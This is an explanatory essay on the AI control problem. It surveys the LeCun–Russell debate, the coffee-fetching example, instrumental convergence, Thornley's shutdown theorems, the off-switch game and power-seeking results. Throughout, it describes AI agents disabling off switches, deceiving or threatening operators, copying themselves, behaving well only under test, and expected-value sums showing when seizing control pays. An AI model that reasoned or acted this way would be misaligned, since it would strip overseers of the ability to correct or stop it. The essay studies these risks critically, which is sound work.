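# Who would build AI systems that cannot be stopped, and why

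## What the question asks

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is the question of whether people can still restrict, change or switch off an AI system once it is running, even if it has become more capable than they are. Most software does not raise this question, because it runs on computers whose owners can switch them off. Some researchers nevertheless expect that advanced systems could escape this kind of control. People most often respond by asking who would be foolish enough to build a machine that nobody can turn off.

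Yann LeCun has been among the strongest proponents of that reply. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and spent years as chief AI scientist at Meta. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, he said that an advanced AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, Fortune). He also said at the event that machines would certainly outsmart people one day, though not for many years.

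His confidence rests partly on the view, which LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador set out in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply them. They argued that humans like to dominate because they evolved as quarrelsome primates, not because they are clever. Orangutans, which live mostly alone, are clever without having that drive. Machines never went through natural selection, so in this view they have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in. LeCun is also confident because he expects engineers to make progress gradually. He said in Paris, as TechSpot also reported, that they might first build a machine with the abilities of a rat, which could not take over even if it ran in a data centre. In Time's interview *Yann LeCun*, he compared the fear of a sudden takeover to imagining that the builders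 of the first transatlantic jet would load a thousand passengers without testing it first.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same case a year before the article with Zador, in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. One can always imagine a Doomsday Computer that is malevolent, always on and tamper-proof, he wrote, and the way to deal with it is "Don't build one." He thought the disaster stories refuted themselves, since they need humans brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI and moronic enough to hand it the universe untested. (He also wrote that he knew of no project to build a general AI. Several large companies now pursue one openly, so that part of the case has gone.)

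The question is who would build AI systems that cannot be stopped, and why. There is a serious argument that nobody would, because nobody wants to buy a machine they can't switch off, the early versions will be weak enough to study, and the builders would be among the victims if things went wrong.

### Fetching the coffee

Pinker ended by quoting Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, who had said that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down; they just call it building bridges. Russell himself is less reassured about AI. When LeCun posted his article with Zador on Facebook in 2019, Russell replied in the comments, and the resulting thread is still one of the clearest records of the disagreement.

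Russell described a toy decision problem in which a machine is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a nearby human will switch the machine off first, and the machine has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the human would step in one time in a hundred. The machine would then get the coffee 99 times out of 100 if it left the human alone, and every time if it pressed the button. Because only coffee earns reward, pressing the button is the better plan, however small the chance of interruption. This is true even though nobody programmed the machine with fear, hatred or a survival instinct.

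LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it belonged to a fantasy world. He said real designers would build safeguards into the objective and keep a way to add more when the machine did something unforeseen. People could still physically attack the machine, he argued, and a second machine built only to neutralise it would beat it, because specialists beat generalists. He also said the coffee machine would no longer have a reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. He agreed that cars without brakes would kill people, but asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave the brakes out.

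Zador argued instead that pressing the button is "optimal" only because Russell set the problem up that way. A real robot would have to consider that people might retaliate if it attacked them. He added that a robot too powerful for retaliation to threaten it could put a force field around its off switch and leave everyone unharmed. Russell pointed out that a machine nobody can ever switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

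Russell is right on the narrow point that a machine can have a reason to disable its off switch even if no one designed it to seek power. His coffee machine is a counterexample to the reasoning behind LeCun's later claim in the thread that "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such". But a toy problem with one reward and one convenient button cannot show that real systems will behave this way, and later formal work finds that the result holds only under certain conditions. LeCun can also reasonably reply that designers will write better objectives than "coffee".

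Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the thread, asked why anyone would build machines whose goals conflict with human values. Russell answered that people do it all the time. His example was LeCun's own employer, Facebook, which had tuned its platform to maximise clicks and then dropped that target because it was the wrong one. LeCun found this unremarkable, since the company had corrected the side effects when they appeared. Both readings are fair, because the company did change course, but only after it had applied the wrong objective to a very large part of humanity.

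By the end of the dispute, LeCun suggested that he and Russell agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update a machine's objective. In his view, they perhaps differed on the risk of accidentally producing a powerful system whose objective is both bad and impossible to modify.

### The same quarrel in 1960

The concern predates modern AI. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in a 1949 essay, later excerpted by Vice, that every bit of independence given to a learning machine is a bit of possible defiance. His 1960 paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argues that because machines act faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". It uses the fable of the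 sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns. It then gives a better example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off at any time, but he saw no reason to until the damage was done.

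Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should be sure its purpose is the one they really want. He also doubted that capability and obedience go together. A slaveholder, he wrote, wants his slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible.

One of Wiener's examples was a checkers program that had learned to beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel disagreed with Wiener in a reply published in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces his central argument, that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and produces nothing that nobody put in. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He was still critical of Wiener's 1960 article in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*,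 a later comment that praised another of Wiener's papers as level-headed by contrast.

Samuel wrote that the intentions a machine seems to show are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". This leaves a gap in his reply, because Russell's whole case concerns the subsidiary intentions. If a programmer gives a machine the goal of fetching coffee, the intention to disable its off button follows from that goal.

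### The terms

A goal-directed system, or agent, is an AI system that chooses actions because it predicts they will bring about some outcome. A navigation app that sends a driver down a side street because it predicts an earlier arrival is a simple agent. A thermostat that switches on at 19 degrees is not an agent, because it predicts nothing. In 2019 LeCun could fairly object that almost no AI systems were agents in any strong sense, since developers trained them in advance and they then ran without reference to the objective. That objection is now out of date, because companies sell agents that plan and carry out long pieces of work.

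An agent's final goal is what it pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues only as a means. If a woman sets an alarm to catch a train to see her sister, the visit is her final goal, and the alarm and the train are instrumental. If her sister cancels, she goes back to sleep. For the same reason, LeCun was right that the coffee machine no longer has a reason to survive once the coffee has arrived. This is less comforting when the final goal can never be completed. Another participant in the thread gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. Being switched off would always interfere with that goal.

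A corrigible system tolerates or helps human attempts to correct it, change it or switch it off. A good builder is corrigible in this sense because he stops when the client tells him to, even if the wall is half built and he thinks the client is making a mistake.

The safety tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer. A speed limiter on a delivery van, for example, adds some minutes to every round. LeCun's comparison with brakes favors his case because brakes carry almost no safety tax. A car that can't stop is worthless to its buyer, so carmakers would fit brakes even if they cared only about profit. Is an off switch that works on a very capable AI more like the brakes or the speed limiter? If it is like the brakes, LeCun's confidence is well placed.

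### What "unstoppable" can mean

In films, an unstoppable machine is one that resists being shut down. It disables its off switch, deceives its operators or copies itself elsewhere. Researchers call this shutdown resistance. The textbook example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which stops people from switching it off because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

But a system that doesn't resist being shut down can still keep running if no switch reaches every copy. LeCun's data centre with an off switch is in one place and has one owner. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, there is no single place to switch it off. Meta began releasing its Llama models in 2023, while LeCun was its chief AI scientist, and deleting Meta's own copy of one would not affect the copies other people hold. LeCun reminded Russell that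 a virus has no intelligence and can still kill a person, meaning that simple things can bring down clever ones. A virus that has spread is also very hard to recall, as is a published model.

A system may also keep running because nobody uses its working off switch. The people in charge may learn of the trouble too late, like the owner of the bottle factory. They may depend on the system too heavily to do without it, or disagree about who has the right to end it. Russell said of Facebook's platform that "we cannot switch it off". The obstacle he meant was the corporation that runs the platform, which exists to make a profit and wants to keep it on, rather than any technical limit.

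These problems should be kept separate because fixing one can leave the others in place. A perfectly corrigible model is, for practical purposes, unstoppable once a million people have downloaded it, while a model that resists shutdown may only need to be unplugged if it runs on a single disconnected computer. The problems can also reinforce each other, since a system could resist shutdown by spreading copies of itself or by making itself too useful to lose.

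### How one could come to exist

There are three routes to such a system:

1. Somebody wants one and builds it on purpose.
2. Somebody builds a useful system, and it turns out to be hard to stop.
3. Somebody can see that control is weak and goes ahead anyway.

"Don't build one" is good advice for anyone who wants an unstoppable machine, and nearly everyone would take it. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and acted as a kind of moderator in the 2019 thread, worried about the exceptions. He asked how anyone can guarantee that no single human will release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or, more likely, greed for power. This problem matters less when fewer people are able to build such a system.

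When the danger is a by-product, the advice applies to no one, because no one ever decides to build the unstoppable version. LeCun's own sentence allows for this, since it holds only if developers realise that the system is unsafe and then stop. He has real grounds for expecting them to realise it, namely gradual progress and heavy testing, but he also granted in the thread that early jetliners lost their wings. Aviation became safe partly because engineers studied the wreckage, which works when the first failures are survivable and their causes are clear. Unlike an engine on a test stand, a capable agent might also be able to detect that it is being tested, and might behave better there than anywhere else. Bengio added that as systems grow more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react.

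A developer who knowingly accepts weak control has already noticed the danger, so the outcome depends on whether the work is stopped. Richard Mallah, also in the thread, pointed to the strong pressure to make money from AI before it is sufficiently safe. A firm that thinks the risk is small, the prize large and its rivals close may be reasoning well from its own position, so "stupid" is the wrong word for it. Today's main type of language model, which produces text one piece at a time, is a mild example. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reports that LeCun agrees with many safety researchers that these models are uncontrollable, but considers them too weak to be a threat. He means that nobody can fully govern what they produce, not that they can't be switched off. Still, developers knew of this weakness and built the models anyway, because they were useful and the danger looked small.

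Researchers may disagree about how small a risk is acceptable. Bengio guessed that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and that Russell would not accept the remaining 0.1% when human existence is at stake. A developer who accepts a 0.1% risk also accepts it for everyone else. If ten developers each took that risk independently, the combined risk would be about 1%.

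## Whether pursuing a goal gives a system reason to avoid being stopped

Russell's coffee machine is one case of an argument older than his exchange with LeCun. Stephen Omohundro made it in *The basic AI drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual form in *The superintelligent will* (2012). Bostrom claimed that a few instrumental goals would help an agent with almost any final goal, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. Staying switched on is the plainest example of such a goal. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, who is one of the argument's critics, sets it out in three steps:

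1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it preserves itself.
2. So, for a wide range of goals and situations, agents are likely to try to preserve themselves.
3. So, for a wide range of goals and situations, agents are likely to avoid shutdown.

A machine usually has to be running to get its work done. There are exceptions, such as a machine whose task is to switch itself off, but people would pay for few of them.

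Even if running would help an agent reach its goal, the agent will try to keep running only if three more conditions hold. It must know that people can switch it off, it must be able to do something about it, and it must have no other goal that counts more heavily against resisting. *The shutdown problem* (Elliott Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from Google's AI lab DeepMind, which fails the first two conditions, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. (Words like "know" and "want" mean here that a system acts as if it knew or wanted something. The argument doesn't depend on whether it has an inner life.) Much of the dispute is about the third condition.

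### The coffee sum

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the machine. There is a 10% chance that somebody switches the machine off before it has finished, and disabling the switch takes time and effort worth 0.01. If the machine leaves the switch alone, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. If it disables the switch, it is certain to get the coffee, and the value is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so it disables the switch.

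In Russell's original story, the system lost nothing by pressing the button, so any chance of interruption was enough to justify it. If tampering involves some loss, a small enough chance of interruption no longer justifies it. If that chance were 1%, both choices would have an expected value of 0.99. In general, tampering is worthwhile when the chance of interruption multiplied by the value of the task is greater than the loss from tampering.

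A designer can make leaving the switch alone the better option by adding a penalty of more than 0.09 for touching it. With a penalty of 0.10, disabling the switch scores 0.89, while leaving it alone still scores 0.90. This is roughly what LeCun meant when he said that real designers would build safeguards into the objective.

A penalty of 0.09 is right only for a coffee worth 1. If the same machine has a task worth 100, its expected value is 90 if it leaves the switch alone and 99.99 if it doesn't, so the penalty has to exceed 9.99. Thornley raises this worry about trained systems. An aversion to tampering might be strong enough in training but too weak when the agent discovers a chance to achieve its goal on a scale it has never encountered before. Developers can't simply set an enormous penalty, because they instil such aversions by rewarding and penalising behaviour, and Thornley argues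 that no one understands these systems well enough to measure the result.

The penalty also has to cover every form of tampering. An agent trained until it reliably stops blocking a person's way to the button could still hide what it is doing, talk the person out of pressing the button, make threats, get another agent to block the way, build a decoy button, or create a copy of itself that ignores the real one. Thornley grants that developers could train against each trick in turn. But they would not know whether the agent had learned to leave the button alone or only to avoid those particular tricks.

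The calculation assumes that tampering works, which Zador would not have accepted. Suppose people notice the attempt with some probability and respond by switching the machine off. Tampering is then worth 0.99 minus that probability, so the machine does better by not tampering when the chance of detection is above 9%. This is somewhat reassuring about machines that are bad at tampering. But a machine that behaves well because it might be caught will have an excellent record until it gets good enough at tampering, and then it will stop behaving well.

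Most useful machines would also work for longer than it takes to fetch one cup. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a machine that receives a reward of 1 at every step and that people switch off with probability *p* at every step. Each reward is worth *γ* times as much as the same reward one step sooner, where *γ* is less than 1. If the machine leaves people in charge, its expected total reward is 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)). If it seizes control at the start, it loses the first step's reward and a further amount *C*, but can no longer be switched off, so its total is *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − *C*.

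When *γ* is 0.99 and *p* is 1%, leaving people in charge is worth about 50 and seizing control is worth 99 − *C*. The machine therefore does better by seizing control if *C* is less than about 49 steps' reward. When *γ* is 0.9, the values are about 9.2 and 9 − *C*, so seizing control is worse even if *C* is zero. The model is crude, since a takeover never fails in it, but it does show that the case for seizing control depends heavily on how much weight the machine gives to future reward.

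### Mixed goals

Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that certain things would help an agent reach a goal with the claim that the agent will go after those things. The first can be true when the second is false. Human beings also have goals that money or power would serve, and most of them don't rob banks. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases his main objection on this. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

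In the coffee calculation, the machine's other goals supply the penalty. If one of them is to respect people's wishes, and overriding those wishes carries a penalty of 0.10, the machine leaves the switch alone. So anyone who concludes that artificial agents will resist shutdown must give a reason to think that the agents' other goals are too weak to prevent this, and Thorstad is right that the bare argument gives none.

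Ignorance about an agent's goals undermines both the claim that disaster is likely and the claim that the agent will let people stop it. Thorstad is addressing people who make the first claim, and they do need evidence about what agents will care about. A company about to release a capable agent is making the second claim, so it needs to know that the agent's other concerns will outweigh its reason to avoid being stopped, for every task the agent might take on and every kind of tampering it might think of.

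### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel proposed a solution in *The off-switch game* (2017). Their machine tries to do what a particular person wants, though it is unsure what that is, instead of pursuing a fixed goal such as fetching coffee. It can act straight away, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to stop it.

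Suppose the machine is considering an action that is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine defers to a person who knows what she wants and chooses accordingly, she will allow the action when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −20, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average. That is 6 more than acting at once, because the person prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6. The machine therefore has a reason to protect the off switch, since the person's decision whether to use it depends on information that the machine lacks.

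Now let the person make mistakes. Say she gets it wrong at the same rate in both cases, sometimes stopping good actions and sometimes allowing bad ones. At an error rate *e*, deferring is worth 7 − 13*e*, which still beats acting alone until she is wrong about 46% of the time. That seems very forgiving, since she need only be a little better than a coin toss. It becomes much less forgiving as the machine grows more confident:

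| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which the machine does better to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

If a machine is 99% confident that it knows what a person wants, and she errs one time in thirty, she is no longer worth consulting. If it is certain, it has nothing to learn from her, and the slightest delay or chance that she will make a mistake is enough for it to go ahead without her. It will do so even if its confidence is unjustified, and if it is wrong about what she wants, it will treat her attempt to stop it as her error.

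So the game shows a builder how to give a machine reason to accept an off switch, at least while the machine has something to learn and regards people as decent judges of their own interests. A more capable machine may well conclude that it has less to learn and that people judge badly. Thorstad, who counts this approach among the standard solutions, refers readers to Sven Neth's *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025) for objections to it.

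### Thornley's theorems

All these sums involve machines that add up numbers and take the largest total. Thornley wanted a result that covered a wider class of agents. In his set-up, an agent faces a shutdown button that people might press. It can leave the button alone, try to make pressing less likely, or try to make pressing more likely. Its choice changes only the odds of a press and has no effect on what happens after a press or after none. The theorem has six conditions:

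- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and works out what each action would lead to.
- It does not mind tampering as such. Two histories that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button are equally good to it.
- If it finds two prospects equally good, it does not care when some of the probability moves from one to the other.
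- Its preferences are consistent in the sense that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first to a lower one, with the second making up the rest.

Thornley proves that any agent meeting these conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed whenever it prefers the future in which the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to get it pressed whenever it prefers the other future. An agent that doesn't mind tampering faces the same two possible futures whatever it does now, so its actions differ only in how likely they make each one. It therefore picks the action that makes its preferred future most likely.

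The shutdown-seeking half of the theorem rules out rewarding the coffee machine for being off as a way to stop it from resisting shutdown. If being off is worth 1.2 and the coffee is worth 1, the machine presses its own off button instead of making coffee.

An agent with no preference between a short run and a long one would have no reason to interfere with its shutdown button, but Thornley's next theorem suggests that a useful agent will seldom lack such a preference. He imagines an agent that discovers facts and can find anywhere from 0 to 5 of them in either a short or a long run. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. For example, if it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer that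 short run to a long run with one. In at least 30 of the pairs, then, the agent prefers one run to the other and so has a reason to interfere with the button.

This assumes that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. People often do neither. Someone may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music, even if the salary in law rises slightly. Some proposed designs, covered in a later section, are meant to give agents such gaps in their preferences.

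His remaining theorem covers agents that must give something up to tamper, as the coffee machine gives up 0.01. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, a modest requirement for a useful research assistant. Under the theorem's conditions, it would also give up the 50 facts today if doing so prevented a shutdown and let it find the 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent would give up more to prevent the shutdown.

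Thornley asked of each condition whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether that would keep the agent easy to shut down. He found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes. For example, an agent that cannot think even one step ahead would be safe enough but would have few uses.

### The dog and the dropped snack

Thorstad accepts the proof but doubts that it describes the case people worry about. He gives the example of his dog, who picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it if left alone, but prefers to drop it once he has heard the command. In Thorstad's view, the first theorem concerns an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request to stop gives the agent new information, since people seldom demand a shutdown without a reason, and the agent should now think it more likely that carrying on will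 end badly. The request also changes the agent's options, because tampering with the button would now mean disobeying. An agent that cares about human wishes would mind disobeying, so it would no longer meet the condition that it doesn't mind tampering.

This is a good objection, because the theorem leaves out the most ordinary way of getting someone to stop, which is to tell them to. But the objection's point about learning repeats the argument of the off-switch game and has the same weakness, since an agent that is nearly certain of its goal, or thinks its operators panic easily, will learn little from their request.

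The part about disobedience has a different gap. An agent that only dislikes disobeying orders has a reason to avoid hearing them. A child who would never defy a call to come in for bed may still play at the far end of the garden so as not to hear it. Thorstad recognizes that this matters, since his own definition of the problem asks for agents that do not try to prevent shutdown requests. Whether a real system would behave like the dog or the child depends on its training, and neither philosopher can settle that with a proof.

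### Counting goals

Another group of results is meant to show that most possible goals lead an agent to avoid shutdown. The best known is in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and four colleagues. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each.

A small example shows how pursuing a goal can give a system reason to avoid being stopped. Suppose a machine must choose between being switched off for ever, staying in room A for ever and staying in room B for ever. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these options in six ways. Being off gets the top reward in two of the six, so in the other four the best plan is to keep running. With ten rooms, being off would be best in only one case in eleven.

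Turner and colleagues prove a general version. As Thorstad presents it, they define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there on, averaged over the rewards it might have:

Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, with later rewards discounted by *γ* at each step. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which Turner and colleagues subtract because power is about the future. E is the average over possible rewards, and the fraction at the front stops power from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. They then take any beliefs about the rewards and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way. If one state offers a copy of every option another state offers, the first has more power in at least as many of the shuffled versions as the second. Under some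 further conditions, moving to the state with more options is also the best action at least as often. Such models usually represent shutdown as a state with no way out, so shutting down tends to be the best action less often. Turner and colleagues concluded that these agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They only conjectured that the agents would also gather resources at other people's expense.

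Thorstad argues that we can learn little from counts like these about a machine that somebody has actually built, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on a shuffled version of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most shufflings of his values would favour one of the many crimes he could commit against her instead, but it isn't luck that he helps her, because his upbringing did not give him his values at random.

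He also shows that the count depends on how the modeller represents the off state. He replaces it with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the machine counts sheep and can never leave. Because Dreamland contains more options than the rooms do, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either developers can make machines harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible machine would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it will do. I think this is the most damaging objection to this family of results, because it relies only on the theorem itself.

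Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to extend the counting argument to trained agents. They assumed that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its behaviour in training. Those rewards could assign almost any value to situations the agent has never met, and most of the possibilities would give a far-sighted agent reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that what a model learns in training also shapes what it does in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes, for example, will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it never met one in training. He does accept the more modest worry that current training may include too few shutdown requests for models to learn to accept them in new situations.

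A 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divides the universe into regions and lets an agent move resources between them. The agent drains the regions it cares little about. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad replies that the designers set how much the agent cares about each region, and that an agent made to care a lot about the human region would move resources into it.

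J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental divergence* (2025) is a more sympathetic criticism that looks for what can be saved. In Thorstad's summary, Gallow finds that if we assume little about an agent's design, only a few instrumental goals remain: keeping options open, keeping one's present goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Seizing power over people is not among them, and might even close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to deal with.

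Gallow's list is less reassuring on the narrower question of whether people can stop a machine. The tendencies he still accepts are the ones that would make a system harder to switch off or correct, because shutdown closes off nearly every option and retraining changes an agent's goals. But these are only tendencies, and a system's other goals could easily outweigh them.

### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophe

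Thorstad's remaining objection is that even proving that an agent would avoid shutdown does not prove that it would cause a catastrophe. The agent would also have to resist shutdown when continuing would ruin humanity, and ruining humanity would badly set back most goals worth giving a machine. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives the example of an agent that is slightly misaligned because it values people drinking green tea a little too much. To accept the overthrow of humanity, an agent would have to care far too little about people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything. To illustrate how unlikely he finds this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it declined for sensible reasons.

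That exchange shows that the model could recognise a monstrous plan when Thorstad described one. It is weak evidence of what an agent would do during a long task, and Thorstad himself distinguishes between understanding a moral reason and acting on it. But he is right that the theorems concern whether an agent tampers with a switch, and that getting from there to the end of humanity requires premises about the agent's values that nobody has proved.

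A system can be hard to stop without threatening humanity. An agent trading badly on a company's account may do a lot of damage in the hour it takes to shut it down. Even if it would never harm people on purpose, it may resist being shut down because it puts slightly too much weight on finishing its task.

### The builder who never asked

In these arguments, a builder asks a system for something like coffee or facts, and that goal gives the system a reason to avoid being turned off, even though the builder never asked for self-preservation. LeCun can still hope that designers will build in enough to offset that reason.

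A machine could also come to pursue staying on for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) starts from the fact that developers often train systems on people's choices, and that people choose things partly for what they lead to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. A system that learns from her choice may conclude that she loves vegetables.

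A small mistake of this kind can do a lot of harm. Suppose a machine scores −1 for passing through a waypoint, then 100 for reaching a prize, and then needs 100 steps on average to get back to the waypoint. Each round takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 a step. Suppose also that people like to see the machine at the waypoint, because the prize comes next, and it learns to value the waypoint at +5 instead of −1. By these values, staying at the waypoint earns 5 a step, while completing rounds earns only about 1.03. The machine therefore stays there forever, and the people who wanted the prize lose 1 a step.

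Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 case in which an agent learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there instead of finishing the level. They argue that something similar could happen with shutdown. If people want a machine to shut itself down, they will approve of the steps it takes towards doing so. A machine that learns to value those steps for themselves has a reason to stay on and keep taking them. They give no experiment for the shutdown case, so it is only a possibility, but the machine would have this reason to stay on even though its builder had asked it to shut itself down.

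The more ordinary risk comes from qualities that builders ask for. Customers want an agent that can tell a good result from a slightly better one and will accept a loss today for a larger gain next week. Under Thornley's theorems, an agent that makes finer distinctions will more often care whether someone presses the shutdown button, and a more patient agent will give up more to influence whether that happens. Short-sighted agents would be easier to stop, but they would be worse products.

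## Why developers might build such systems: arguments and models

A developer could avoid much of this trouble by building systems that don't plan, or that know too little about the world to see that people can switch them off. Joseph Carlsmith examined why developers might build capable planners anyway in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

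Carlsmith had in mind systems that outperform the best people at something that brings power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of how the world works. He calls them strategically aware because that model is good enough for them to predict what would happen if they had more computing power or stopped people from turning them off. A Go program can plan, but it isn't strategically aware because its model covers only the game, not computers, money or people.

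### Flammable tables

Suppose people pay well for tables, and the cheapest wood burns easily. Carlsmith would say that carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if nobody wants a fire and buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, developers can have an incentive to build strategically aware planners even if no customer asks for one.

He considers usefulness the strongest incentive to build systems that plan. Much of what people want done, such as launching a product, running an experiment or winning an election, requires choosing actions by their likely results in unfamiliar conditions, with few chances to try again. It also requires understanding what other people want and who controls what. A system that can't do these things leaves most of that work to its owner. Even a system that only answers questions may do better if it can plan which data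 to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

Planners may also be the cheapest systems to build with current methods. Most useful tasks come with little training data, so training one system that learns new tasks quickly may cost less than building a separate system for each. These methods also make it hard to keep a model ignorant of data centres, AI companies and off switches, because its training data includes a large part of the internet.

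Finally, planning may emerge in a system whose designers did not intend it. If planning helps with a very wide range of tasks, heavy training might produce it even on a task that seems not to need it, such as predicting text. The designers might not be able to tell. Several simple systems could also behave like a planner once somebody connects them.

Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness, and says he would take real comfort from learning that planners have no special advantage. He also gives reasons to doubt his own case. He thinks people have a poor record when they claim that a machine will need the same abilities humans use to do a task. In 2021 it was unclear whether the best program for the strategy game StarCraft used high-level planning, though one might have expected the game to require it. Self-driving cars managed with a narrow view of the world rather than the broad understanding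 of their surroundings that might have seemed necessary.

A company could also combine systems that do not plan on their own into one that does. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a firm automates its chief executive's job with several systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the chosen plan into tasks. The combined system is directed at raising earnings, although none of its parts is. People can do some of the steps themselves to keep a check on the rest, but Carlsmith expects pressure to remove people from the process as the machines get faster.

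The table example leaves out the price of fire-resistant wood. If it costs only a little more than ordinary wood, a decent carpenter will use it or a fire code will require it, but at ten times the price, most tables will still be made of ordinary wood. Likewise, whether developers build safe AI depends on the safety tax, and the dispute over tools and agents is largely about how high that tax is.

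### Tools, agents and services

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that developers could get the benefits of advanced AI without building agents. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that warned about dangerous AI. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he agreed that agents with general intelligence would be dangerous but thought they were unnecessary.

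Karnofsky's example of a tool, which the forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. He said that tools and agents both start by working out which action would score best by some measure. A tool then shows the result to a person, while an agent carries the action out. Because programmers can separate these steps, he thought they could build a very capable system and leave out the part that acts. He expected this to be the normal form of advanced AI.

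Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, later revised) that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want". He argued that people would rather have the money than excellent advice about which stock to buy in the next few microseconds, and would rather be at their destination than have directions to it.

His economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a whole process becomes when one part of it speeds up. Suppose a machine takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes ten minutes to check it. If the machine becomes a hundred times faster, the whole process still takes just over ten minutes, and the person's check accounts for 99% of that time. Removing the check would have doubled the speed of the original process, but it would make the new one about a hundred times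 faster. So each increase in the machine's speed gives its owner more reason to stop checking its work.

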